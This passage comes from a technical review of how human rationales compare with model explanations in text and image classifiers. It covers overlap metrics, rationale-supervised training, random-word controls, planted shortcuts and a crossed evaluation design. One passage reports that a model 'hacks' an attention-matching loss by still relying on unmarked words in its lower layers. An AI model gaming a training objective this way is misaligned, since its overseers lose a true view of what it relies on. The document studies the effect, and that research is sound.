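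Across the ImageNet models, higher overlap also didn't correlate with how well their features transferred to a new dataset, CIFAR-100 (small pictures in 100 categories), given one example per category. These pictures usually contain a single object, so using the background may not lower a model's score. Aggregate overlap is a good way to choose which models to investigate, but finding out what is wrong with them still requires testing them on changed inputs.

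### Confident answers to nonsense

A model can also be confident about inputs that contain no evidence a person could use. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) repeatedly removed the least important word from an input as long as the model's answer stayed the same. They reduced the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" to the single word "did". The model still chose the right answer from the accompanying passage, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

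They applied this to models from before BERT and asked crowd workers to answer the same shortened inputs:

| Task | Average words left | People's accuracy, full input | People's accuracy, shortened input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage | 2.3 | 80.6% | 31.7% |
| Questions about a picture | 2.3 | 76.1% | 40.6% |
| Sentence pairs: entailment | 1.5 | 76.4% | 27.7% |
| Sentence pairs: contradiction | 1.5 | 76.2% | 60.6% |

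(The figures for passages are F1 scores, and 1.5 is the average for all sentence pairs.) Feng and colleagues blame overconfidence, since ordinary training never teaches a model to be unsure when the evidence is missing. When they further trained the models to be uncertain about shortened inputs, accuracy on normal inputs barely changed, and the average number of words left in the questions about passages rose to 5.0.

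This doesn't show that "did" was the model's reason for its answer to the full question. Feng and colleagues found that the importance scores shifted sharply as words were removed, so the last remaining word may have had little influence when the question was complete.

Another of their questions asks where the Broncos practised for the Super Bowl. The passage gives different locations for the Broncos and the Panthers, so any person would mark "Broncos" as important. The explanation method ranked it as the least important word, and the model kept its answer when the word was removed. Feng and colleagues blame the model for this, not the method. A changed-input test could check their diagnosis. If the question asked about the Panthers instead, a model that ignores the team's name would keep the old answer. If the answer changed correctly, the model does use the name, and its only fault is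 that its confidence doesn't fall when the name is missing.

### Accuracy and human alignment in image models

In image recognition, better models may even agree less with people. In *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022) compared 84 networks with maps of the parts of ImageNet pictures that people considered important. The maps came from online games in which players revealed parts of a picture so that a partner could recognise it. Fel and colleagues correlated each network's gradients with these maps and divided the result by 0.66, the correlation between maps from two halves of the players.

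Alignment rose with accuracy to a peak of 38%, for the network DenseNet121, and then fell. The most accurate network, ConvNeXt, classified 85.8% of the pictures correctly but had an alignment of only 22%, the same as a network with 63% accuracy. Only half of the networks did better than the average human map, which mostly marks the centre whatever the picture shows.

Some of the trend could be method error, since the comparison relied on gradients. *Saliency strikes back* (2023) found that max-pooling, a step in many convolutional networks that keeps only the largest of several neighbouring values, adds checkerboard patterns to gradients. The amount of this noise depends on the architecture, so a ranking of networks by alignment may partly reflect how noisy their gradients are.

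Fel and colleagues also asked 199 people and the networks whether pictures contained an animal when only some of the most important pixels were visible. People had 550 milliseconds to respond. The more accurate networks again tended to resemble people less in how quickly their accuracy rose as more pixels appeared. Because this test needs no saliency map, it is better evidence that the difference lies in the models. But people had chosen the visible pixels, which would put a network that relies on valid evidence elsewhere in the picture at a disadvantage. Similarly, human rationales were less sufficient for RoBERTa than for simpler text classifiers.

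The team then trained four networks to match the human maps as well as the labels, a procedure they call the neural harmonizer. One transformer's alignment rose from 28.7% to 72.6% and its accuracy by 4%. It also became more like people on the animal test, which the training had not targeted. For this network at least, the original difference from people was not necessary for accuracy.

Later work has mostly built on these findings. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) restates the trade-off. *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* (2023) applies the harmonizer to 14 networks and makes a similar claim about models of the visual cortex. *Evaluating alignment between humans and neural network representations in image-based learning tasks* (2023) found that harmonized networks were slightly more human-like on average on two outside datasets, but this effect was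 much smaller than the gain in map alignment.

None of this shows whether the accurate networks are at fault. Fel and colleagues consider two explanations equally likely: the networks may have become better than people at the task, or they may be exploiting shortcuts in ImageNet. ImageNet's labels contain errors, so higher accuracy on them doesn't show which explanation is right.

### Evidence that people miss

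Fel and colleagues point to biomedical tasks as a better place to look for models that outperform people, because the labels can come from biology instead of human judgement. Suppose a network predicts from a tissue image whether a tumour will return, and relies on an area that no pathologist marked. The area may contain a real sign of the disease, or a stain that one hospital uses for its most serious cases.

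The network should first be tested against a label that doesn't depend on the people whose marks are in question, such as whether the tumour returned. If the label came from pathologists' opinions, every case where the network detected something they missed would count as its mistake. Second, the network should stay accurate on images from hospitals with different equipment and procedures. A third check is to edit the images. If changing only the stain alters the prediction, the network is using the stain, whose colour can't affect whether the tumour returns. If the prediction stays the same after that change but depends on the structure of the unmarked tissue, and that structure also predicts recurrence in new patients, the network is probably using valid evidence. Pathologists could then learn to look for the same structure, and a trial could measure whether this improves their predictions.

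For film reviews, whether a model's different reasoning can be valid depends on what the label means. If "positive" means that readers would judge the text favourable, a model can do little to improve on the judgment of a large group of careful readers. If it means that the reviewer gave the film a high rating, words that no reader would mark can be valid evidence. For instance, a model might learn that reviewers who describe a film's flaws at length before praising it tend to rate it higher than their prose suggests. Testing this would involve removing ratings stated in the review text, using the reviewers' actual ratings as labels, and checking whether the pattern holds for reviews from another site.

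## Training experiments: what changes when models are taught to match people

Comparing finished models shows only whether overlap correlates with accuracy. In a training experiment, researchers can raise overlap deliberately and measure what else changes. This training brings the words in the explanation (E) closer to the words the person marked (H), but it may not change the words the model relies on (M).

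### An extra term in the loss

A network learns by adjusting its internal weights to reduce a *loss*, a number that measures its errors. Normally only errors on the labels count. Rationale training adds a second term:

L = L_label + λ × L_rationale

L_rationale measures how far the model's attention weights or attribution scores are from the person's marks, and λ sets the weight of this term relative to the label loss. The marks are used only during training, so at test time the model receives plain text.

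In "The plot is thin but the acting is superb", a person marked "acting" and "superb", so the target attention is 0.5 on each of these words and 0 on the other seven. Suppose the model's attention is 0.10 on "acting", 0.20 on "superb", 0.30 on "but" and 0.40 in total on the remaining six. One common choice for L_rationale is the mean absolute error, which here is (0.40 + 0.30 + 0.30 + 0.40)/9 ≈ 0.16. If training moves the attention to 0.45 on each marked word, the error falls to about 0.02.

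The model could do this by relying more on "acting" and "superb", or it could keep using "but" in its lower layers, which mix information between positions, and change its attention only in the layer that the loss measures. In the second case, its attention would be closer to the person's rationale but would explain the prediction less well.

### Higher overlap with the same accuracy

Muscato and colleagues trained BERT on HateXplain, whose annotators agree only moderately on rationales. Among the systems they compared were the dataset's original baseline and supervised rational attention (SRA), which pushes one set of BERT's attention weights towards majority-vote rationales:

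| | Original baseline | SRA |
|---|---|---|
| IoU F1 | 0.120 | 0.539 |
| Token F1 | 0.411 | 0.651 |
| Accuracy | 0.698 | 0.696 |
| Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | 0.424 | 0.417 |
| Sufficiency (lower is better) | 0.160 | −0.013 |

The overlap between the model's attention and human rationales rose sharply while accuracy stayed the same, although the IoU score exaggerates the rise because it uses a threshold to count matches. This suggests that attention can look much more human without the predictions improving.

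The comprehensiveness scores are harder to interpret because each model is scored by removing the words its own attention highlights, and these words differ between the models. Similar scores mean that the models depend about equally on their own highlighted words. Testing whether the SRA model depends more on the words people marked would require removing those same words from the input to both models. The better sufficiency score is compatible with SRA having changed what the model uses.

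The original baseline learns from rationales too, but from graded ones and with a different loss, so the table does not compare training with and without rationales. Each system had only one random seed, so gaps of 0.002 and 0.007 could easily be noise. The explanation is attention, which Muscato and colleagues acknowledge may not reflect the model's reasoning.

They also trained SRA towards randomly sampled words, and the results show that even the rise in overlap is not always due to the human marks. On HateXplain, the random words gave an IoU F1 of 0.557, slightly higher than with the human rationales, although accuracy fell to 0.659. On the Portuguese dataset, they gave an IoU F1 of only 0.373, compared with 0.716 for the human rationales, and accuracy was 0.904 with both. The random words may include some that annotators marked.

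### Checking with explanations the loss does not touch

If training has changed what the model relies on, the change should also appear in the results of explanation methods that were not used in the loss. Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, tested this with a RoBERTa-type model trained on film-review sentences. They measured overlap as AUC, the probability that a marked word ranks above an unmarked one, so a random ranking would score about 50. ALTI and DecompX are attribution methods that track each word's contribution through all the layers, and attention rollout combines the attention weights from all layers.

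| Training | AUC, top-layer attention | AUC, attention rollout | AUC, ALTI | AUC, DecompX | F1, same source | F1, four other sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 35.6 | 27.9 | 59.0 | 58.5 | 94.4 | 90.1 |
| Top-layer attention, ordinary loss | 78.6 | 27.9 | 64.5 | 58.4 | 94.3 | 91.0 |
| Attention rollout, strict limit | 63.2 | 89.1 | 87.9 | 76.9 | 91.1 | 88.1 |

(The last column averages their results on two sets of film reviews, Yelp reviews and Amazon reviews. All F1 figures are averages over 15 seeds.)

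With the ordinary loss, the AUC of top-layer attention more than doubled, but the AUC of the other methods changed little or not at all. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the model "hacks" the loss by still using unmarked words in lower layers, where top-layer attention can't show it.

The last row answers much of the objection that the other methods might be too inaccurate to detect a real change. Here training minimised label errors while keeping the rationale loss below a strict limit, and the loss measured attention across all the layers, which is harder to satisfy superficially. ALTI and DecompX moved a long way towards the human marks, although they weren't part of this loss either. Since they can detect a change, the small movements in the row above probably mean that reliance changed little.

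The model that did rely more on the marked words classified both familiar and unfamiliar texts less accurately, possibly because the marks leave out useful evidence, such as the word "but". A program had also derived the marks from people's sentiment ratings of individual phrases, and words highlighted directly by people might have reduced accuracy less.

With the ordinary loss, F1 on other sources rose by about one point. Much of this gain came from avoiding bad runs. On the long film reviews, where F1 rose most, the standard deviation between seeds fell from 4.4 to 2.4. It is unclear what prevented the bad runs if the model's reliance barely changed.

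### Random words as a control

In *BERT, are you paying attention?*, Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested whether it matters which words a person marks. For each training text, they picked as many random words as the person had marked, avoiding the marked words where possible, and trained the model's attention towards these instead.

On 500 of the film reviews that Zaidan and colleagues had collected, BERT reached an F1 of 0.74 without attention training. With one common loss function it reached 0.92, whether the target was the human rationale or random words. Across five loss functions, the human rationales did better in three cases, worse in one, and equally well in one. With only 100 reviews they did better in four of five, so the random words were not a perfect substitute. Still, a study that had compared only 0.74 with 0.92 would have credited the human marks with the whole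 gain. (Each figure averages three seeds, and the 0.74 has a standard deviation of 0.16, so stability again accounts for part of it.)

Herrewijnen and colleagues think that the attention target acts as noise, which makes it harder for the model to memorise its training texts. To test this, they shuffled the labels so that the model could learn them only by memorising. BERT began to overfit after about 100 training steps without attention training, but not with it, and the curves for human and random targets looked much alike. Noise probably isn't the full explanation, though, because training the model to spread its attention evenly over all words also constrains it, yet gave about the same results as no attention training.

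They also checked the models with SHAP, which the loss didn't use. On a full set of film-review sentences, training towards human rationales raised attention's AUC from 0.49 to 0.83, while SHAP's fell from 0.64 to 0.61. This fits Ferreira and colleagues' results.

### A case where the marked words mattered

Herrewijnen and colleagues then planted a shortcut in 500 film reviews. In a share of the positive training reviews, every sentence ended with an exclamation mark, and in the same share of the negative ones, with a question mark. These are BERT's F1 scores with a squared-error loss on attention:

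| Share of training reviews with the shortcut | 25% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified test reviews: no attention training | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.55 |
| Unmodified test reviews: human rationales | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| Unmodified test reviews: random words | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| Reversed punctuation: no attention training | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Reversed punctuation: human rationales | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
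| Reversed punctuation: random words | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

When the shortcut was common, training on human rationales kept BERT useful on normal reviews, but training on random words did not. The random targets never included exclamation or question marks, so the benefit can't come only from drawing attention away from the punctuation. This is the study's best evidence that the marked words themselves help. The labels alone no longer make clear that the sentiment is in the words, but a person's highlights do.

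Even with this protection, BERT still got most reviews wrong when the punctuation was reversed, so it must have kept using the shortcut whenever it was there. DeBERTa, a later model, was less prone to learning this shortcut. With it, human and random targets gave almost the same scores on unmodified reviews in most comparisons, though human rationales sometimes helped more when the punctuation was reversed.

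The improvement did not show up in the SHAP explanations, even though predictions on changed inputs showed a difference in behaviour. That makes the earlier SHAP result less conclusive. Ferreira and colleagues have the stronger evidence on this point, since their comparison included a model in which the other attribution methods did show a change.

### Gains on some tasks but not others

Human rationales might help most when the evidence is a small part of a long text. *What to Learn, and How* (Carton, Kanoria and Tan, 2021) gives an example from MultiRC, a dataset of questions about passages. In the passage, Susan has five friends and calls all of them, and the question is how many people she called. A system that selects words and then classifies from them did not select the word "five" and answered wrongly. Given only the sentences a person had marked, it answered correctly.

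They trained systems of this type with and without human rationales. Each cell gives accuracy, then the F1 between the selected words and the human rationale:

| | MultiRC | FEVER | e-SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain BERT, no selection | 68.1 | 90.2 | 89.7 |
| Selection without human rationales | 67.2 / 22.2 | 88.3 / 22.6 | 88.9 / 40.6 |
| Selection trained on human rationales | 67.0 / 46.5 | 90.7 / 68.4 | 87.8 / 58.7 |
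| Best modified version | 71.2 / 57.1 | 91.5 / 81.2 | 90.1 / 59.6 |

The simplest way of training the selector on human rationales more than doubled overlap on MultiRC but did not change accuracy. On e-SNLI, overlap rose and accuracy fell. Both improved only on FEVER.

Carton and colleagues traced part of the problem to penalising missing words and irrelevant words equally. On MultiRC, human rationales stopped helping the classifier once about 40% of their words were missing, while adding the same number of irrelevant words did much less harm. Some of the modified versions, including the best ones on MultiRC and e-SNLI, therefore penalise missing words more heavily. On all three datasets, the best version lets the classifier see the whole text, with the selected words tagged as important. These best versions raised accuracy over plain BERT by three points on MultiRC and one point on FEVER.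 The 0.4-point gain on e-SNLI was not statistically significant.

The MultiRC gain supports rationale training, but some of it may come from the search, since the winner was the best of 72 variants. The experiment also had no random-word control. The more accurate system is less transparent in one respect, because its classifier now sees the whole text and may rely on words other than the selected ones.

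Choosing better rationales has not solved the problem so far. Carton and colleagues ignored rationales from which the classifier could not predict the right label. This made no difference on MultiRC and lowered accuracy on the other two datasets. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) trained four small transformers on six datasets and found in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* that more sufficient rationales were not more likely to improve classification. Attention training helped their BERT model on texts about new topics, but the effect varied between tasks and models. Results also vary when language models train on written explanations. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) found in *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets* that this could reduce performance.

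### Rationales or more labelled texts

Someone with a fixed annotation budget also needs to know whether labelling more examples would help more than collecting rationales. Metzner, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can Human Clinical Rationales Improve the Performance and Explainability*, using a model that sorted cancer pathology reports by the site of the original tumour, with 69 possible sites. They added 96,679 expert highlights to the training data as separate short texts, each with its report's label, and left the loss unchanged. As a control, they instead added the same number of new labelled reports.

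| Training data | Accuracy, basic model | Accuracy, model with extra attention layers |
|---|---|---|
| 87,252 reports | 0.885 | 0.900 |
| The same reports plus rationales | 0.888 | 0.904 |
| The same reports plus new reports | 0.903 | 0.908 |

The new reports helped more in both models. With only 100 to 1,000 rationales for each of ten common sites, results were erratic. The basic model's F1 for prostate cancer rose from 0.816 to 0.836 with 1,000 rationales, but its F1 for stomach cancer fell from 0.789 to 0.766.

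The model with extra attention layers also gave more weight to the words experts had highlighted after it was trained on rationales. But for attention to single words, adding new reports to the training data produced a similarly high overlap. Higher overlap after rationale training may therefore come from the extra training data rather than anything specific to the highlights.

The control favors the added reports in one way, because a new report averages several hundred words, while a highlight averages about 14 words from a report the model already has. The comparison is fair for deciding what to annotate if both take similar effort, but it doesn't isolate the value of the highlighted words. To do that, Metzner and colleagues could have added random passages of the same length from the same reports. When they removed the highlighted words and trained only on the remaining text, the basic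 model's accuracy was still 0.881, which suggests that the highlights contain little the model can't find elsewhere.

### Controls for crediting the rationales

These experiments suggest several comparisons to run before attributing an improvement to what people marked:

| Control | Other explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| The same model without the rationale loss, with equally thorough tuning and several seeds | Better settings or a lucky run |
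| Random words, equal in number to the marked ones | A general benefit of constraining attention |
| More labelled texts for the same annotation time | A benefit that extra data would also bring |
| Attribution methods that the loss does not use | A change only in the part of the model that the loss measures |
| The human rationale removed from the same test texts, before and after training | Higher overlap without greater dependence on the marked words |
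| Texts in which a known shortcut is absent or reversed | Better scores that still rest on the shortcut |

The benefit of collecting rationales should be compared with the benefit of spending the same time on more labels. Highlighting roughly doubled the time per review for most of Zaidan and colleagues' annotators, so 1,000 reviews with rationales should be compared with roughly 2,000 with labels only. Highlighting may still be the better use of that time if reviews are scarce or an expert has to read each one closely anyway.

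## Combining the tests: an evaluation that can tell the causes apart

Each test rules out some causes of a disagreement and leaves others open. A planted pattern tests the explanation method and a changed-input test examines the model that people actually use, but neither tests both. Running the tests together on one dataset fills many of these gaps, and the order matters because some results are hard to interpret without others.

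### Five steps on one dataset

Suppose a team has a classifier for film-review sentences, an explanation method with low overlap, and 200 test sentences.

1. Measure the annotator ceiling. Have three people label each sentence and mark the words that support their label, then compare their marks with each other. If the explanation overlaps with people about as much as they overlap among themselves, there is little disagreement to explain. If people agree no more than chance, their marks can't serve as a reference.
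2. Validate the explanation method. Train another model of the same type on data with planted patterns, and check how often the method finds them. At least one pattern should need two words, because "but" only matters in combination with others.
3. Mask the human rationale, the explanation and random words in turn, and record how much the original model's prediction drops each time.
4. Change the inputs. Edit the words that the model seems to depend on but people didn't mark, have several people label the edited sentences, and check the model's predictions.
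5. Compare correct and incorrect predictions. Explain the label the model predicted, and report the results for right and wrong answers separately.

This order saves work. Annotation needs no model, so a team can find out that the human marks are unusable before training anything. If the explanation method misses planted words, the team can replace it before studying its explanations. Masking comes before the edits because it shows which words are worth editing.

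Training a second model may take too much compute if the classifier is a large language model. Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025) avoided this in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* by putting the known evidence in the prompt. For example, they asked where the football club Newport County has its headquarters and supplied a passage that wrongly says Ankara. A model that answers "Newport" without the passage but "Ankara" with it must have used the passage, so a good explanation should highlight it.

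They tested four explanation methods on five language models. Integrated gradients and attention did poorly in most settings, and every method got worse as the passages got longer. With two passages, integrated gradients tended to favour the later one and attention the earlier one. A similar bias within a sentence could distort overlap scores. In the film sentence, the person marked two words, both near the end, so a method that favours later words would match the person's choice whichever words the model had used.

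Masking gives a fair comparison only if the sets contain the same number of words. Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024), in *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*, compared explanations made of single words, pairs of words and pairs of phrases. The top-ranked pair of phrases contains more words than the top-ranked single word, so they removed more of the shorter items to make the total number of words removed the same for each type.

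Wrong predictions need a standard other than the human rationale. In *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification* (2019), an explanation of a wrong prediction scored well if people who saw it guessed the same wrong label as the model. By that standard, "thin" is a good explanation for a model that called the film sentence negative. A method whose overlap is just as high on mistakes as on correct answers deserves suspicion, since it may highlight what people expect regardless of the prediction. (There is an innocent explanation too. A model can look at the right words and misread them, as when it takes "not bad" for criticism.)

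### Crossing methods, models and annotators

The team's low score comes from one method, one model and one set of human marks. In a *crossed design*, every method explains every model's predictions on the same texts, and the team scores each explanation against each annotator. Three methods, three models and three annotators give 27 combinations. With 200 sentences, that makes 5,400 scores from only 600 human rationales. Each score can be written as

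score = overall average + method effect + model effect + annotator effect + text effect + interactions + noise

An interaction means that the effect of one factor depends on another, for example when a method works well on one model and badly on another. These invented averages contain no interactions:

| Average overlap (illustrative) | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
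| Method B | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Method C | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.39 |

The explanation method accounts for 94% of the variance in this table and the model for 6%. Within each column, the model and the human marks stay the same and only the explanation changes, so the gap between 0.56 and 0.42 cannot come from what model 1 relied on. Someone who had used only method B would have been too quick to attribute the disagreement to the model.

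Method A may score high because it favours words that people like to mark, so its score doesn't show that it is right. The agreement between B and C doesn't show that they are right either. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), which studies flood detection in radar images, also makes the point that methods in close agreement can be wrong together.

Agreement means even less when the methods are closely related. In *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026), DeepLIFT and integrated gradients had rank correlations above 0.9 on three collections of network traffic. Both methods were applied to the same neural network with the same rule for choosing a reference input, so the paper doesn't count this as an independent check. One version of DeepLIFT converges to integrated gradients when the input changes in small enough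 steps, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes. On one of the same collections, LIME and SHAP had a correlation of −0.14 for a single network. A crossed design should include methods that differ this much in how they work, and only the planted test can show which to trust.

#### When the model matters most

If overlap varies mainly with the model, whichever explanation method is used, the models probably rely on different words, which can happen even when their predictions match. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) made 93,510 comparisons between models on 24 datasets and found that model type was the main source of differences in explanations among models with equivalent predictions.

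Explanations can also differ between models of the same type. In *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning*, Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2023) trained 20 LSTM news classifiers that differed only in their starting values. All were about 91% accurate and gave nearly the same outputs, but their explanations often differed considerably. The team running the evaluation therefore needs to train each type of model several times. With one run each, it could mistake a difference between two runs for a difference between BERT and RoBERTa.

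A model effect can also arise because one model is harder to explain with all the chosen methods. Atanasova and colleagues offer a partial check. For pairs of networks with the same design, they measured how similar the internal activations were on each text, and whether similar activations went with similar explanations. If a method gives very different explanations for two networks that process a text almost identically, the difference probably comes from the method. Even if two models really do rely on different parts of a text, that doesn't show that either model is at fault.

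#### When people or combinations matter most

Variation between annotators may be noise or a stable difference in how they work. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) separates the two by randomly reassigning each text's written explanations among the people who explained that text, 5,000 times. On one dataset, the average annotator effect was 0.0385 with the real names and 0.0065 after shuffling, so the differences were small but systematic. The same test would work for highlights. If one person always marks whole phrases, the team should report scores for each annotator and correct for the number of words each one marks.

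Interactions are the most troublesome result because they make it unsafe to generalize about a model or a method. Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, measured how much explanations of chest X-rays stayed the same when networks received further training. InceptionV3's old and new explanations overlapped more than DenseNet201's with one method (IoU of 0.777 against 0.699) but less with another (0.643 against 0.690). They used only images that every network classified correctly before and after the training, so corrected mistakes can't explain the reversal. If overlap with human rationales behaves like this, the team has to run the planted test separately for each type of model.

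The analysis can find interactions only if its model includes them. *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) splits the variance of its scores between two factors with an additive model, and acknowledges that any interaction ends up in the unexplained remainder. Scores for individual texts and repeated training runs make it possible to separate an interaction from noise, which can't be done with only the nine averages in a table like the one above.

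Some of the noise may come from the methods' settings. Müller and colleagues found that a popular software library's default sample counts, 50 for LIME and 25 for a version of SHAP, were too low for many of their models. Running each method several times on the same prediction before the main comparison would reveal this problem.

Averages can hide instability as well. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) split the variance of scores for automatically written descriptions of features inside language models. For one score, the random choice of example texts accounted for 59% of the variance, and the design they wanted to compare accounted for less than 7%. The average scores looked stable, but the features with the highest scores changed almost completely from one sample to the next. They stress that they tested the scores' reliability, not their validity.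 The same limit applies to the crossed design, since a method can give the same wrong explanation every time.

### What each pattern of results suggests

| Pattern of results | Most likely reading |
|---|---|
| Annotators agree little more than chance, or new annotators accept the unmarked words as evidence once someone points them out | Poor human reference |
| The method misses planted words, and masking the human rationale lowers the prediction much more than masking the explanation | Method error |
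| The method finds planted words, masking the explanation lowers the prediction most, and the model gets edited texts with clear labels wrong | Model fault |
| The same planted and masking results, but the model gets the edited texts and texts from another source right | Different valid reasoning |
| The method misses planted words and the model gets edited texts wrong | Method error and model fault |
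| Overlap is high, but the model gets edited texts wrong | Model fault that the overlap score missed |
| Masking any of the three sets changes little | No verdict: several words may carry the same evidence |
| The two masking measures favour different explanations | No verdict until the team decides what the explanation is for |

Human rationales can be a poor reference even when the model's reasoning is also different and valid. For example, a model may make sensible use of the word "but", and readers may agree, when asked, that the word matters. If readers don't see why a word matters but it keeps predicting the right label on new data, the model may have found evidence that people overlook.

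Shanklin and colleagues proved that masking measures can conflict, so the team should decide what counts as a pass before it sees the results. If the tests don't settle the question, the team can use the last two rows to report that.

### Updating the probabilities

The earlier Bayes calculation gave method error, model fault and different valid reasoning a probability of one third each. A low overlap score barely changed those probabilities, but the further tests change them a lot. The numbers are again illustrative, and the calculation assumes that the annotator step has already ruled out a poor human reference.

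Suppose the explanation method passes its planted test. This would happen with probability 0.1 if the disagreement comes from method error, and 0.8 under each of the other causes. Then

P(method error | both results) = (0.368 × 0.1) / (0.368 × 0.1 + 0.316 × 0.8 + 0.316 × 0.8) ≈ 0.07

Next, the model fails a changed-input test. The probability of this is 0.9 under model fault. It is 0.2 under different valid reasoning, because an oddly worded edit can mislead a sound model. Under method error it is 0.5, because a bad explanation is weak evidence of how well the model handles edits.

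| Result | Method error | Model fault | Different valid reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low overlap | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| The method passes the planted test | 0.07 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| The model fails the changed-input test | 0.06 | 0.77 | 0.17 |

If the model had passed the changed-input test instead, different valid reasoning would have risen to 0.82 and model fault would have fallen to 0.10. The planted test separates method error from the other two causes but can't distinguish between those two, while the changed-input test can distinguish between them but can't separate method error from them.

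Multiplying the likelihoods like this assumes that the results are independent once the cause is fixed, so if we knew that the model was at fault, one result wouldn't help us predict another. The assumption fails when two tests share a weakness. Suppose the team runs a second changed-input test that also exchanges "thin" and "superb". The odd phrase "thin acting" could mislead a sound model in both tests. Treating the second failure as independent evidence would raise the probability of model fault from 0.77 to 0.91, although the team has learned almost nothing new. The problem is even clearer with token F1 and IoU, which both measure the overlap between the human rationale and the model explanation. Masking tests also share a weakness with explanation methods that delete words, because broken sentences affect both.

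The likelihoods are also uncertain. A method that finds an artificial token may still misreport an ordinary word like "but". If the chance of passing despite method error is 0.4 instead of 0.1, the final probabilities are 0.21, 0.65 and 0.14. Model fault is still the most likely cause, but method error can no longer be ruled out. Teams should try several plausible values and report whether the conclusion changes.

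### A smaller version

A team with one model and one person's marks can still run a useful evaluation:

- Ask a second person to mark 50 of the texts under the same instructions.
- Run one planted test with a single word and one with a pair of words.
- Compare two explanation methods that work in different ways.
- Mask the human rationale, the explanations and random words in those 50 texts.
- Write about 30 edits for the most suspicious word, and have two colleagues confirm the labels.
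- Read the explanations of the model's mistakes separately.

The second person's marks give only a rough ceiling. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026), two annotators who sorted explanations into categories agreed on 71.4% of 21 cases. The 95% confidence interval ran from 50.0% to 86.2%, so their true rate of agreement could have been mediocre or very good. With 100 cases and the same rate, the interval would still run from about 62% to 79%. The two annotators later discussed their differences and agreed more often. Such a discussion is useful, but the team should measure agreement on texts that the annotators mark independently afterwards.

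If there is time for only one test beyond the overlap score, the changed-input test is probably the best choice. It needs neither a trustworthy explanation method nor agreed human rationales, and a failure on clearly labelled texts is a problem whatever caused the low overlap. But without the planted test, a failed changed-input test leaves method error at 0.35 and model fault at only 0.53 in the illustrative calculation. The team would know that the model makes mistakes, but not whether the explanation shows why.

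Without several models or annotators, the team can't estimate how much the choice of model or annotator affects the result. It should limit its claims to the model and method it tested, and not claim that the method works on BERT in general.

### Which steps published studies leave out

Several studies combine some of these tests. The table shows which ones they include:

| Study | Agreement between annotators | Known evidence | Masking | Changed inputs | Right and wrong answers |
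|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atanasova and colleagues | no | no | yes | no | together |
| Fayyaz and colleagues | no | no | yes | no | together |
| Brandl and Eberle | for some texts | no | yes | no | mostly right answers only |
| Muscato and colleagues | yes | no | yes | no | together |
| Sun and colleagues (2024) | no | no | yes | no | together |
| Sun and colleagues (2025) | no human rationales | yes | no | no | by source of the answer |

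Atanasova and colleagues come closest to the crossed design, but they used a single human reference for each text, so their results can't show how much the scores depend on the annotator. Muscato and colleagues used several annotators, but only one type of explanation and one training run per system. Fayyaz and colleagues masked all three sets of words, so theirs is the most complete masking comparison of the six.

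The two frameworks by Sun and colleagues would complement each other well, because one measures agreement with people and the other checks explanations against known evidence. Sun's thesis includes both but applies them to different models and datasets, so a weak result on the evidence check can't help interpret a low overlap with people.

*A Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Explainability in Media Bias Detection* (2026) compares the overlap between human rationales and model explanations with a measure of how well a small part of the network, called a circuit, preserves the model's behaviour. RoBERTa models had some of the highest overlap but often did poorly on the circuit measure, while several BERT models showed the opposite pattern. Neither measure shows which models use bad evidence.

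Herrewijnen and colleagues' punctuation experiment and Bang and colleagues' digit experiment did include changed inputs, but neither compared its result with an annotator ceiling.

Nobody seems to have run all five steps on one dataset. The easiest way to get closer would be to extend Atanasova and colleagues' study, since their code is public and their datasets already contain human rationales. A planted test on their LSTMs would show how much of the low overlap comes from the explanation methods, and edited sentence pairs would show whether BERT's higher overlap goes with better reasoning.
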